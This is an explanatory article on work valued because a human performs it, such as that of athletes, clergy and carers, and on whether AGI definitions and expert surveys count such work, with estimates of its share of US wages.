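# Work valued because a human performs it, and whether definitions of AGI should count it

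## What is work valued because a human performs it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do roughly the whole range of things people can do. There is no single agreed definition, but one of the most influential comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This ties AGI to what people pay for, and sometimes people pay for work because a human does it. Soccer fans buy tickets to watch human players, believers want a human priest, and many parents want a human looking after their children. A machine could match everything these workers visibly do and still not be what the buyer wanted.

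OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the ability to do "most" economically valuable work, so it matters whether work valued because a human performs it is included in the total. The denominator is that total, and coverage is the share of it, by value, that AI can do. The Charter specifies neither the total nor the unit for measuring it. Counting workers gives a star striker the same weight as a warehouse packer, while counting pay gives the striker far more. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but did not define AGI (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that other definitions also leave choices unstated. A phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions,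 and these choices largely determine whether a system meets the definition.

Any estimate of the share of work valued because a human performs it depends on which work is counted in the total. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on tasks from real occupations, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. It draws them from the 9 sectors that contribute most to US output, choosing the occupations in each sector with the largest total pay whose tasks are "predominantly digital". This is a sensible way to test language models, but it excludes soccer players, dancers and priests without considering whether their customers want a human.

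This question had little practical importance for years, because AI was far from outperforming humans at half of economically valuable work. Then in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presented the announcement alongside the Charter's definition. Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users who apply the Charter's wording will need to decide which work counts toward the total, and if AI is near the halfway mark, a few percentage points of disputed work could determine the answer.

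### The provenance test

Human-provenance work is paid work whose buyers value the fact that a human does it, apart from the quality of the result. The provenance test for such work is whether the same output changes in value to the buyer when only the buyer's belief about who produced it changes. If the buyer would pay more on learning that a human did the work, the extra amount is the provenance premium.

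Sport is probably the plainest case. If a soccer crowd found out that the players were lifelike robots, most of the crowd would feel cheated, even if every pass and goal was just as a human team would have played it. The economist Anton Korinek writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that soccer fans won't be equally impressed if superhuman robots beat a human team, and that a ballet audience may be unmoved by a robot that outdances a prima ballerina. Korinek's explanation is partly that spectators want to see a fellow human they can identify with pushing human limits.

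The same exercise works elsewhere. A Catholic who learns that a machine spoke the words of absolution will generally conclude that no absolution took place, even though every word was correct. A parent who discovers that a nursery's patient, affectionate carer was a humanoid robot may withdraw their child, while agreeing that the child was safe and happy there. Someone who bought an expensive bag sold as hand-stitched would likely want some money back if they learned that a machine had stitched it, even if no expert could tell it from a hand-stitched one.

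The test works only if the buyer is convinced that the output is the same. Someone who prefers a human accountant because they expect software to make mistakes is paying for accuracy, and a test that leaves this expectation in place will show a provenance premium where there is none. The test must also change only whether a human or a machine does the work. Korinek notes that people prize the original *Mona Lisa* over a nearly perfect copy, partly because an original is scarce and confers status. A copy by a skilled human painter also loses almost all of the value, so most of that gap doesn't depend on whether a machine made the copy.

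A harder objection, which has some merit, is that the output can't stay fixed in some of these cases because the human is part of it. A practical response is to fix everything a camera or an inspector could record and vary only the maker's identity. For a sprint title or a sacrament, the rules or beliefs that define the act require a human (a constitutive requirement), so using a machine instead may remove all of the value rather than part of it.

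The test also fits tasks better than whole jobs. A priest hears confessions and keeps the parish accounts, but few parishioners would mind if software did the accounts.

### Other reasons why people keep their jobs

Most work that people do today would fail the provenance test, as would much of the work they might still do for some time after AGI. People may do a job because machines cannot yet do it, buyers distrust the quality of machine work, the law reserves the post for a person, or firms are slow to adopt machines that already work. They may also keep a job because they are relatively less bad at it than at other things, which economists call comparative advantage.

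Korinek's paper has a useful list for sorting these. It gives eight things that would still sustain some demand for human workers if AGI arrived, followed by robots that could do any physical work. The last column below applies the provenance test to each item, which Korinek does not do.

| Reason for continued human work | Example from Korinek | Passes the provenance test? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Production and diffusion lags | Government workers, who may keep their jobs longer than car workers | No |
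| 2. Implicit knowledge | Restorers of antique clocks | No |
| 3. Trust and perceived human superiority | Doctors and financial advisers who pass on an AI's advice | No |
| 4. Laws and regulation | Judges, lawmakers, company officers | Not by itself |
| 5. Authenticity of human connection | Therapists, childcare providers | Yes |
| 6. Human identity | Soccer players, ballet dancers | Yes |
| 7. Religion | People who perform religious acts | Yes |
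| 8. AI alignment | People who judge whether AI behaves in line with human values | Arguable |

Korinek calls the first four reasons temporary technical and social barriers, and the last four fundamental human-centric aspects of labor. This division is based on how long each reason might last, while the provenance test is based on what the buyer wants. The two produce similar but not identical groupings.

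The third item is trust. Korinek expects many professionals to become a "human veneer", conveying an AI's diagnosis or advice to clients while knowing that their own judgment would often make it worse. If clients pay for this because they think the doctor is catching errors, they have a false belief about quality, and the demand should fade as the belief does. Some clients may know that the doctor adds nothing medically and still want to hear bad news from a person. Their demand belongs under the fifth item. A client can have both reasons for the same appointment, and sales figures don't distinguish them.

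The first item also involves provenance to a small degree. Korinek attributes part of the delay in adopting machines to long-lasting relationships between businesses, customers and employees, which have a social side. If a customer stays with a human supplier out of affection for that person, the delay partly reflects the customer's preference.

Alignment, the eighth item, is hard to classify. Korinek argues that only humans can be the ultimate arbiters of what counts as aligned behavior, and that an AI left to check other AIs might drift away from human values. Drift is a worry about quality. If an AI gave exactly the verdicts that people would give, the worry would disappear and the work would fail the test. But the work would pass for someone who holds that people should make these decisions even if a machine would make identical ones.

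This second attitude is common enough that another grouping in the economics of AI gives it a category of its own. The grouping has three limits on how far automation will go:

- The *general equilibrium* limit is comparative advantage. Once prices and wages have adjusted across all markets, it can be efficient to leave some tasks to people even if machines are better at everything.
- The *preference* limit comes from people who want a human process. They may find beauty in the fact that a human hand carved the statue, or enjoy watching a person achieve something difficult, or want a listener who feels their distress and doesn't merely recognize it.
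- The *moral* limit comes from people who believe that a human *ought* to do a task, such as sentencing a criminal.

The preference limit is human-provenance work almost by definition, unlike the general equilibrium limit. Whether moral cases qualify depends on why people think a human ought to do the work. If they object to a machine judge because it can't explain its decisions, a machine that explains them better than a human judge would resolve the objection. If they would still object to a machine that gave the same sentence for the same reasons, they value having a human judge for its own sake. Even then, because nobody buys a criminal sentence, judging counts as human-provenance work only if the public, which pays the judge, counts as the buyer.

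### When machines could do the work but have better things to do

Comparative advantage is the reason most likely to cause confusion, because it too leaves people in work after machines have become better at it. Suppose an hour of computing time can translate 100 pages or check 50 tax returns, and an hour of a person's time can translate 2 pages or check 4 returns. The machine is far better at both, but it could translate 2 pages in the time it takes to check a return, while a person could translate only half a page in the time they take to check one. If computing time is scarce, it makes sense to leave some of the returns to people, even though the taxpayer would pay nothing extra for a human. Because AI outperforms humans at both tasks, both belong in its coverage, regardless of who does them.

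Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee much of a wage. Korinek leaves it off the list of eight and discusses it separately, using horses as an example. Horses had a comparative advantage over humans before the combustion engine and still have one, but the engine greatly reduced their economic value.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models more formally a world in which people keep jobs that computers could do. He divides all work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work is essential as the economy grows, and either its quantity or its marginal value rises without limit. Energy production and scientific research are likely examples. *Supplementary* work can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows indefinitely, without its price rising excessively. Restrepo's examples include arts and crafts, hospitality and live performances. His main result is that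 computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain exclusively with people.

Those examples sound very much like human-provenance work, but the mechanism is different. Restrepo writes the amount of any kind of work done, $X$, as

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is human labor, $Q$ is the computing power devoted to that work, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labor. Human and machine work simply add up. Once $\alpha$ units of computing power have done the job, the result is as good as a person's, and nothing in the equation lets a buyer prefer one to the other. People keep some supplementary work because $\alpha$ is high and the work isn't valuable enough to justify it. If an hour of a hotel concierge's work is worth $30 and the computing power needed to replace it could earn $80 elsewhere, the concierge stays.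 The guests needn't care at all.

Restrepo considers the objection that some work needs a "human touch", and replies that enough computing power can make up for any shortfall. He asks whether you would still insist on a human therapist if an AI could perfectly emulate the world's best therapists, was available at any hour, knew you perfectly and never tired. Restrepo thus treats the human touch as a gap in quality, which the model can represent as a high value of $\alpha$.

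This may well be right about what many patients would choose. Someone who would pay $50 extra for a human therapist of equal skill might still switch to a machine if its better therapy were worth $100 more to them. But the switch shows only that the premium is finite. The patient would still pay more for the human at equal quality, which is the comparison the provenance test makes. The reply is much weaker for a sacrament or a sprint title, where better execution doesn't help. For these, $\alpha$ would have to be infinite, and Restrepo's definition of AGI assumes that it is finite for every kind of work.

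### How the denominator can decide the answer

Human-provenance work is the part of the economy where AI could do a task as well as a person and still not supply what the buyer wants. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this affects a threshold.

Suppose that all paid work is worth 100, that human-provenance work makes up 8 of this, and that AI outperforms humans at work worth 48 of the other 92. Suppose also that AI gets no credit for the 8, because buyers of that work don't accept a machine's version as the same thing.

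| | Human-provenance work counted | Human-provenance work left out |
|---|---|---|
| Work at which AI outperforms humans | 48 | 48 |
| Denominator | 100 | 92 |
| Coverage | 48% | 52% |
| More than half? | No | Yes |

The AI and the buyers are the same in both columns, but the AI falls short of "most economically valuable work" by the first count and qualifies by the second. Some surveys of AI researchers explicitly exclude work valued because a human performs it. OpenAI's Charter has no such exclusion, so it can be read either way.

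If human-provenance work, worth 8 of the total 100, is left out, AI needs more than 46 to pass the halfway mark. If it is counted, AI needs more than 50. The choice therefore matters only between 46 and 50, a band half the size of the human-provenance work. If such work were worth only 2, the band would shrink to 1 point, and AI might cross it before the dispute was settled.

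## How have definitions of AGI treated such work?

Most definitions of AGI don't mention work valued because a human performs it. Some exclude part of it as a side effect of another choice, such as ignoring physical tasks. The main exception is a series of surveys of AI researchers, which included an instruction specifically about such work.

### From Turing to "most human professions"

Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen human and an unseen machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing didn't want to "penalise the machine for its inability to shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an airplane, and neither matters when the players communicate only by typing.

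Turing's remark is about bodies, not paid work. But his game also hides whether there is a human on the other end, which is what buyers pay for when work is valued because a human performs it. A machine could hold up a priest's side of a conversation about sin well enough to fool the interrogator. The game does not test whether the machine could absolve anyone, and it does not test soccer either.

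Later definitions focused on work instead of conversation. In 1997 Mark Gubrud, writing about international security, described AI that could take over in almost any part of "industrial or military operations" that would otherwise require human intelligence. The evaluation organization METR quotes this definition in *AGI*, its short guide to the term. Gubrud's wording doesn't cover work in a parish or a stadium, since neither is industrial or military.

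The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in a 2005 essay, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* AI passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and Nilsson measured progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do "acceptably". The test as stated makes no exception for jobs in which people want a human, so the jobs of priest and soccer player count. The result also depends on who decides what is acceptable.

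The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used a similar idea. They asked four groups of experts when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. Among the 170 people who replied, the median year given for an even chance was 2040. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have defined "most" and said whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. Under either reading, a machine could qualify without being able to do the work of a priest or a soccer player.

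### The AI Impacts clause

In 2016 Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the first of several surveys with academic colleagues. They kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but set a much higher bar, which would be met when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, a copy of the questionnaire, follows this definition with two instructions. The first is "Ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", with "being accepted as a jury member" as the example, and the second is "Think feasibility, not adoption."

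The survey probably needed the first instruction because the definition changed from "most" to "every". A few jobs that only humans can hold make no difference if machines have to do most professions, but even one such role, like serving on a jury, could put the milestone off forever if they have to do every task. This is a guess. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) attributes the new definition partly to a fear that people had read the old one as describing a fairly low level of performance.

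The second instruction is for respondents to disregard whether anyone would use the machines once they existed, so slow firms and cautious regulators don't count against the machines.

Jury service shows how narrow the first instruction is. Respondents should ignore the fact that a court won't accept a machine as a juror, but the machine would still have to be better than people at following testimony, judging whether witnesses are lying and arguing with other jurors about the verdict. This is an aspect-level exclusion, which ignores only the part of a job in which being human is itself the advantage.

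The same reasoning applies to other jobs. Respondents should ignore the fact that a church will ordain only humans, but a machine must still write better sermons, give better advice and keep better accounts than a priest. They should also ignore soccer fans' preference for watching people, but they still need to imagine a robot that plays better than a professional, and more cheaply. An occupation-level exclusion, which removes the whole occupation from the denominator, would be much easier for AI to meet because it wouldn't require machines that can do these jobs.

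The clause has two weaknesses. The word "intrinsically" is arguable even for the survey's only example, because courts exclude machines by law and laws can change. Also, in some cases very little of the work remains once the human advantage is set aside. Without the requirement for a priest, absolution is a few sentences that a phone could say aloud.

### Dropping the whole task

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers forecast when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. The tasks came from O\*NET, a widely used database of what each occupation involves. Respondents had to ignore tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans, such as serving on a jury".

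This wording excludes all of jury service, including the deliberation. It also excludes tasks that the law reserves for humans, even if no customer cares who does them. It doesn't clearly exclude the hand-stitched bag, because neither law nor custom stops a machine from stitching, even if buyers pay more when a person does it. Under the AI Impacts clause, that preference wouldn't count, and only the stitching would be compared.

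An invented example shows how far the approaches differ. Suppose a parish pays its priest $1,000 a week, of which $300 is for administering sacraments:

- An occupation-level exclusion removes all $1,000 from the denominator.
- The 2019 wording probably removes $300.
- The AI Impacts clause removes no task at all. It changes how respondents should judge the machine, which has to do well at everything except being human.

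AI Impacts' definition requires machines to do every task and doesn't weight tasks by value, so AI Impacts never had to decide how much money to subtract for an ignored aspect of a task. Anyone who added the clause to a definition based on "most" work by value would have to decide how much to subtract.

The 2019 results can't show how much the choice of exclusion matters. The newly contacted researchers gave an even chance by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also put the original AI Impacts wording to 49 people from the 2016 survey, who gave an even chance by 2076. But the exclusion wasn't the only difference, since the new group was forecasting 90% of tasks and the 2016 group every task.

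### A clause that many readers never saw

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the published paper on the 2016 survey, omits the clause and quotes the definition only as far as "human workers". Its definition of "full automation of labor", the survey's term for the point at which machines could do every occupation, doesn't include the clause either. The journal version (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) prints both definitions the same way.

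The paper's headline forecast was an even chance of AI outperforming humans "in all tasks" within 45 years. Without the omitted wording, a reader could reasonably take that to include serving on a jury or saying Mass, even though respondents had been told to set aside the advantage of being human. AI Impacts gave the full wording on its own results page. The paper on the 2019 survey similarly leaves the exclusions out of the definitions in its main text, though its appendix includes them.

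The clause stayed in use. It appears in the questionnaire from AI Impacts (2022) and appears in full in the paper on the 2023 survey.

### Why do the forecasts for tasks and jobs differ so much?

The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 1,714 of them forecast when machines could do every task, and 774 forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable. Both questions included the clause and the instruction to think of feasibility. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. These are the years by which the averages reached 50% in each round:

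| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest, since even the latest came almost three years before OpenAI's "AGI era" announcement. But the gap is still puzzling, because occupations consist largely of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. After the first survey, AI Impacts noted that full automation of labor logically has to come before high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents expected full automation much later.

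Human-provenance work is a possible explanation. People who think about tasks may imagine translation and coding, while people who think about occupations may imagine priests and nannies and conclude that some jobs will always need a human. Respondents who followed the clause would have set such thoughts aside, but some may not have done so. The full-automation question made the clause easier to forget because it ended by restating the definition as "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply", without repeating the clause.

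Grace and colleagues say that they don't know what accounts for the gap, and human preferences are not among the explanations they list. If the two questions describe the same event, they think that the gap would seem to be a framing effect, meaning that the way the question was put changed the answers. They also suggest that:

- Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as closely connected.
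- Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The occupation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and working through specific jobs may have changed people's expectations.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) make two more suggestions, based on their experience of testing the questions. Respondents may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Or they may have forecast when machines would actually take over the jobs, despite the instruction to think only of feasibility.

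Only the last suggestion would involve human-provenance work, because customers who want a human slow adoption. Law, cost and habit also slow it, so even if that suggestion is right, it wouldn't show that preferences were the main cause. The mistake is at least easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the full-automation forecast as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", the reading that survey respondents were told to avoid.

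There is also some indirect evidence against the human-provenance explanation. Respondents to the occupation question had to name a job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. If they had been thinking about customers who want a human, priests, athletes, performers and carers should have featured heavily. According to the preprint, these were the most common categories:

| Category of job | Answers |
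|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

The category that contains clergy isn't among the top five. Many respondents seem to have named technical work like their own, presumably because they thought it was hard. The evidence is weak, since healthcare includes jobs where patients may want a human, and some respondents may have chosen the arts for the same reason. But it gives little support to the idea that work valued because a human performs it explains most of the 69-year gap.

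Small changes in the questions can also shift these forecasts by many years. In 2023, some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance of it happening by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. Removing the clause for a random half of respondents would test its effect directly, but both versions of the question in the 2016 questionnaire include it.

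AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, according to Grace (2025) in *FAQ*, and the results were "coming soon" as of October 2025. The 2026 review still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI differently, to mean "human-level machine intelligence", which it defines as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition leaves out a soccer player's physical skill and doesn't address whether a priest has to be human.

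### Current definitions

OpenAI's Charter has no clause like the one from AI Impacts, and it does not define what it means to outperform a priest or a soccer player. A robot striker that scores more goals than humans outperforms them at soccer, but far fewer people may buy tickets to watch it.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, sets out five levels. METR summarizes them as running from "Emerging", which matches unskilled humans in non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms all skilled humans. Leaving out physical tasks excludes soccer, but it also excludes plumbing and warehouse packing, where few customers care whether a human does the work. The levels still cover much of what a priest or a therapist does, because talking and listening aren't physical tasks in this sense.

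Morris and colleagues also argue that a definition should depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, because deployment involves legal and social obstacles. This is close to "feasibility, not adoption". It suggests that a congregation's refusal to accept a machine wouldn't count against the machine, although the paper has no explicit rule for cases where having a human do the work is part of what people want.

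METR's own definition of AGI is AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". This also excludes soccer, because it is physical, and "vast majority" means an AI could fail at a priest's job and still meet the definition. METR also lists definitions based on economic results, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world GDP. These don't depend on the share of human work AI can do, so the question of whether to count priests' work doesn't arise.

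The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most detailed of the recent definitions. Its milestone requires a commercially available AI system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional "in every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The institute asked its panel in what year most panelists would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

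This definition leaves out soccer players because their occupation is mainly physical. Priests are a bigger problem for it than for the Charter, because the AI has to pass in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. Suppose a priest has 20 relevant tasks, and 3 of them count only if a human does them. A machine could outperform the priest on at most 17 (85%), so priests alone could keep it from reaching the milestone. If the same job were divided into 40 tasks and still only 3 required a human, the machine could reach 92.5% and pass.

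The panelists might ignore the problem and judge the machine only on how well it performs. The definition doesn't specify whether they should.

The table compares the main definitions. Where the wording doesn't settle a case, the last two columns give the most natural reading.

| Definition | What machines must do | What it leaves out | Priest | Soccer player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Pass as human in typed conversation | Everything else | Only conversation counts | Left out |
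| Nilsson | Do people's jobs acceptably | Nothing stated | Counted | Counted |
| Müller and Bostrom | Do most professions as well as a typical human | Nothing stated | Counted, but AI can fail | Counted, but AI can fail |
| AI Impacts | Do every task better and more cheaply | The advantage of being human | Counted, apart from being human | Counted, apart from being human |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 wording | Do over 90% of listed tasks better than the median worker | Tasks restricted to humans by law or culture | Sacraments probably left out | Playing matches possibly left out |
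| OpenAI's Charter | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Nothing stated | Unclear | Unclear |
| DeepMind's levels | Match or beat humans across non-physical tasks | Physical tasks | Mostly counted | Left out |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat top professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Mainly physical occupations and physical tasks | Counted, and could block the milestone | Left out |

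## How much of today's economy is work of this kind?

How a definition treats human-provenance work matters only if such work makes up enough of the economy. No government publishes a figure, because labor statistics record which jobs people do but not why customers want a person to do them. Estimates for the United States can range from about 0.2% to about 27% of all wages, depending on which jobs they include. A few percent seems most likely, though that figure relies partly on guesses about care work.

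The estimates below all use the same total, a US wage bill of $10.85 trillion. This is the number of US jobs in May 2025 (155,495,730) multiplied by average annual pay ($69,770), both from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Wages suit the question better than sales because definitions like the one in OpenAI's Charter are about work, and much of the price of a soccer ticket goes to people other than the players.

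### Athletes, performers, clergy and craft artists

The narrowest estimate includes only the occupations where the case is clearest:

| Occupation | Jobs | Average pay | Total pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 15,070 | $206,180 a year | $3.11 billion |
| Actors | 55,000 | $58.29 an hour | $6.67 billion |
| Musicians and singers | 36,180 | $60.46 an hour | $4.55 billion |
| Dancers | 8,130 | $30.83 an hour | $0.52 billion |
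| Disc jockeys and other entertainers | 24,470 | $31.30 an hour | $1.59 billion |
| Clergy | 57,200 | $66,860 a year | $3.82 billion |
| Craft artists | 4,580 | $49,740 a year | $0.23 billion |
| **Total** | **200,630** | | **$20.49 billion** |

Dividing $20.49 billion by $10.85 trillion gives 0.19%, or about one dollar in every 530.

Assuming a full-time year of 2,080 hours inflates the figures for performers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives only hourly pay for these jobs because performers generally don't work full time all year. If they work half of those 2,080 hours, the total falls to 0.13% of wages.

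A larger error in the other direction is that the wage survey leaves out self-employed people, including many musicians, craft artists and professional golfers, and seems to miss most clergy. O\*NET's *Virginia Employment Trends 21-2011.00* gives a national figure of 262,000 clergy for 2024, more than four times the number in the wage survey. FRED's *Employed full time* (2025), which uses a household survey, gives 332,000 full-time clergy for that year. That figure also excludes the self-employed, so self-employment can't be the main reason for the gap. A likelier reason is that the wage survey draws its sample from unemployment insurance records, and US churches are generally exempt from that insurance. There is a similar gap in the catch-all category for other religious workers, where the wage survey has 15,760 people and O\*NET's *Religious Workers, All Other 21-2099.00* has 88,400.

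The share remains small after correcting for this. With 332,000 clergy on the same average pay, the total rises to $38.9 billion, or 0.36% of wages. If the athletes, performers and craft artists also earned three times what the survey records, it would be $72 billion, or 0.67%. They would have to earn more than five times the recorded amount to bring the total to 1%. The national wage bill also leaves out self-employed people, so the true share would be a little lower than these corrections suggest.

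Including borderline occupations would change the estimate about as much as including the missing workers. Adding the 248,950 coaches and scouts to the original table would raise it from 0.19% to 0.33%, but it isn't obvious that fans care whether the coach is human.

Another way to measure this is by industry, as the economist Philip Trammell does in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay about workers' share of income once machines can do everything people can. Trammell calls a good "human-intrinsic" if human labor is part of what it is, as human performance is part of a concert. The whole US arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up 1.1% of GDP, slightly less than mining at 1.2%, and its wages come to less than 0.6% of GDP. With GDP at roughly $30 trillion, those wages are less than about $180 billion, or 1.7% of the wage bill used here.

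That is about nine times the narrow estimate, mostly because an industry count includes everyone who works in the industry. This sector includes casinos, gyms and amusement parks. The country has 397,830 amusement and recreation attendants, about twice the total in the table above, and few visitors would mind if a machine checked their tickets. The sector leaves out churches and film studios, but this omission is probably smaller than the overcount.

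### The relational sector

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas uses a far broader category, a "relational sector" in which "the human aspect is part of the value" of what people buy. It includes the arts and luxury crafts, but also education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services. Imas puts employment in these service categories at nearly 50 million.

Seven of the broad occupational groups used by the Bureau of Labor Statistics add up to about the same number, which makes it possible to estimate what such a sector earns:

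| Occupational group | Jobs | Average pay | Total pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 9.8 million | $108,700 | $1,068 billion |
| Education and libraries | 9.1 million | $67,540 | $615 billion |
| Food preparation and serving | 13.7 million | $37,150 | $508 billion |
| Healthcare support | 7.9 million | $40,800 | $322 billion |
| Community and social service | 2.7 million | $63,410 | $169 billion |
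| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.0 million | $79,790 | $163 billion |
| Personal care and service | 3.3 million | $41,070 | $134 billion |
| **Total** | **48.5 million** | | **$2,979 billion** |

This is 31% of jobs and 27% of wages. These shares are best treated as an upper bound on human-provenance work, since they include some workers who never meet a customer, such as the 477,450 dishwashers and 41,550 medical transcriptionists. Fast-food and counter workers alone earn $124 billion, six times the total in the narrow estimate, and most of their customers presumably come for the food.

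Even when workers and customers do meet, only part of the pay is for being human. The country's 3.4 million registered nurses earn $343 billion, or 3.2% of all wages. Hospitals pay them to give the right drug at the right dose, change dressings, and notice when a patient is getting worse. Patients may also take comfort in having a human nurse, but few would accept one who got the doses wrong. Schools likewise pay teachers mainly to explain fractions, mark homework and keep 25 children in order.

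Imas says these workers provide judgment, attention, memory, warmth and presence. Judgment and memory are matters of quality, so a machine could match them, and the provenance test would then show no premium. Attention and warmth are harder to classify, since some people would say a machine can only imitate them. This mix isn't really a fault in the essay, which is about where spending and jobs might go as AI makes other goods cheap and doesn't claim that the pay of 50 million people is entirely for being human.

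If *f* is the fraction of pay in this sector that buyers give purely because a human does the work, human-provenance work there accounts for 27% × *f* of all wages. That would be 2.7% if *f* were 10%, and just under 7% if *f* were 25%. Experiments have measured what buyers will pay for a human maker in particular cases, but these results are too narrow to give a value of *f* for every nurse, cook and teacher.

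The relational sector leaves out some work that is valued because a human performs it, so it isn't a strict upper bound. These seven groups exclude judges, nannies whom families employ directly, and workers who hand-stitch expensive bags. But the omitted amounts look small by comparison. The 24,030 judges and magistrates, for example, earn about $3.5 billion in total.

Trammell objected in a comment on the essay that people still spend "a share of ~0 on human performers". That is consistent with Imas's figure of nearly 50 million workers, because most of them are teachers, nurses, carers and restaurant staff rather than performers.

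### Which jobs does the public want to keep human?

Another approach is to ask people. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations for their 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*. They wanted to find out which objections to AI would fade as it improved and which would remain, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains.

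Downes, Cranefield and Wu (2026) report in *Morally Repugnant AI?* that each person read short descriptions of 10 randomly chosen occupations, which gave 23,570 ratings in all, or about 25 per occupation. For each occupation, people said whether AI with its current abilities should assist the workers, and whether it should take over their core tasks completely. They then answered again while imagining AI that did the core tasks better than humans and at much lower cost.

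If someone opposes automation in the first case and supports it in the second, their objection was about performance. If they still oppose it, they may object on principle, but they may also not believe in the imagined AI or may worry about the workers. Friis and Riley therefore measured objections on principle separately. People rated their agreement with seven statements, including that "this job should remain off-limits to machines" however advanced AI becomes, and that they would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing it. Each occupation's average rating was its "moral repugnance" score, from 1 to 7. An occupation counted as morally repugnant to automate only if the whole 95% confidence interval around its score was above the midpoint of 4.

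The results were:

| Finding | Share of occupations | Approximate number out of 940 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority supports automation with current AI | 30% | 282 |
| Majority supports automation with better, cheaper AI | 58% | 548 |
| Automation is morally repugnant | 12% | 113 |

Support nearly doubled once people assumed that the AI was better and cheaper, so concerns about performance explained much of the resistance. About 42% of occupations still lacked majority support, but most of these weren't in the morally repugnant group. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), which republishes a Harvard article about the survey, mentions nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers as jobs where better technology alone wasn't enough to persuade people.

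The off-limits group includes caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reprints the paper's abstract, lists scores for several occupations. Of these, clergy scored highest at 5.91, and childcare workers scored 5.86. Administrative law judges and marriage and family therapists both scored about 5.6, athletes 5.52, and file clerks 2.17. SUFE adds funeral directors and artists to the jobs that people want to keep human.

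Clergy, childcare workers and athletes are standard examples of human-provenance work, so their place near the top is reassuring. The statement about feeling betrayed also comes close to the provenance test, since only the customer's knowledge of who did the work changes. But the survey measured opinions, not purchases. People who never go to church rated clergy, and nobody had to pay extra for a human therapist or give up a better and cheaper machine. Riley also warned that people might be less comfortable with automation once it starts happening. The true demand for humans could therefore be higher or lower than the survey suggests.

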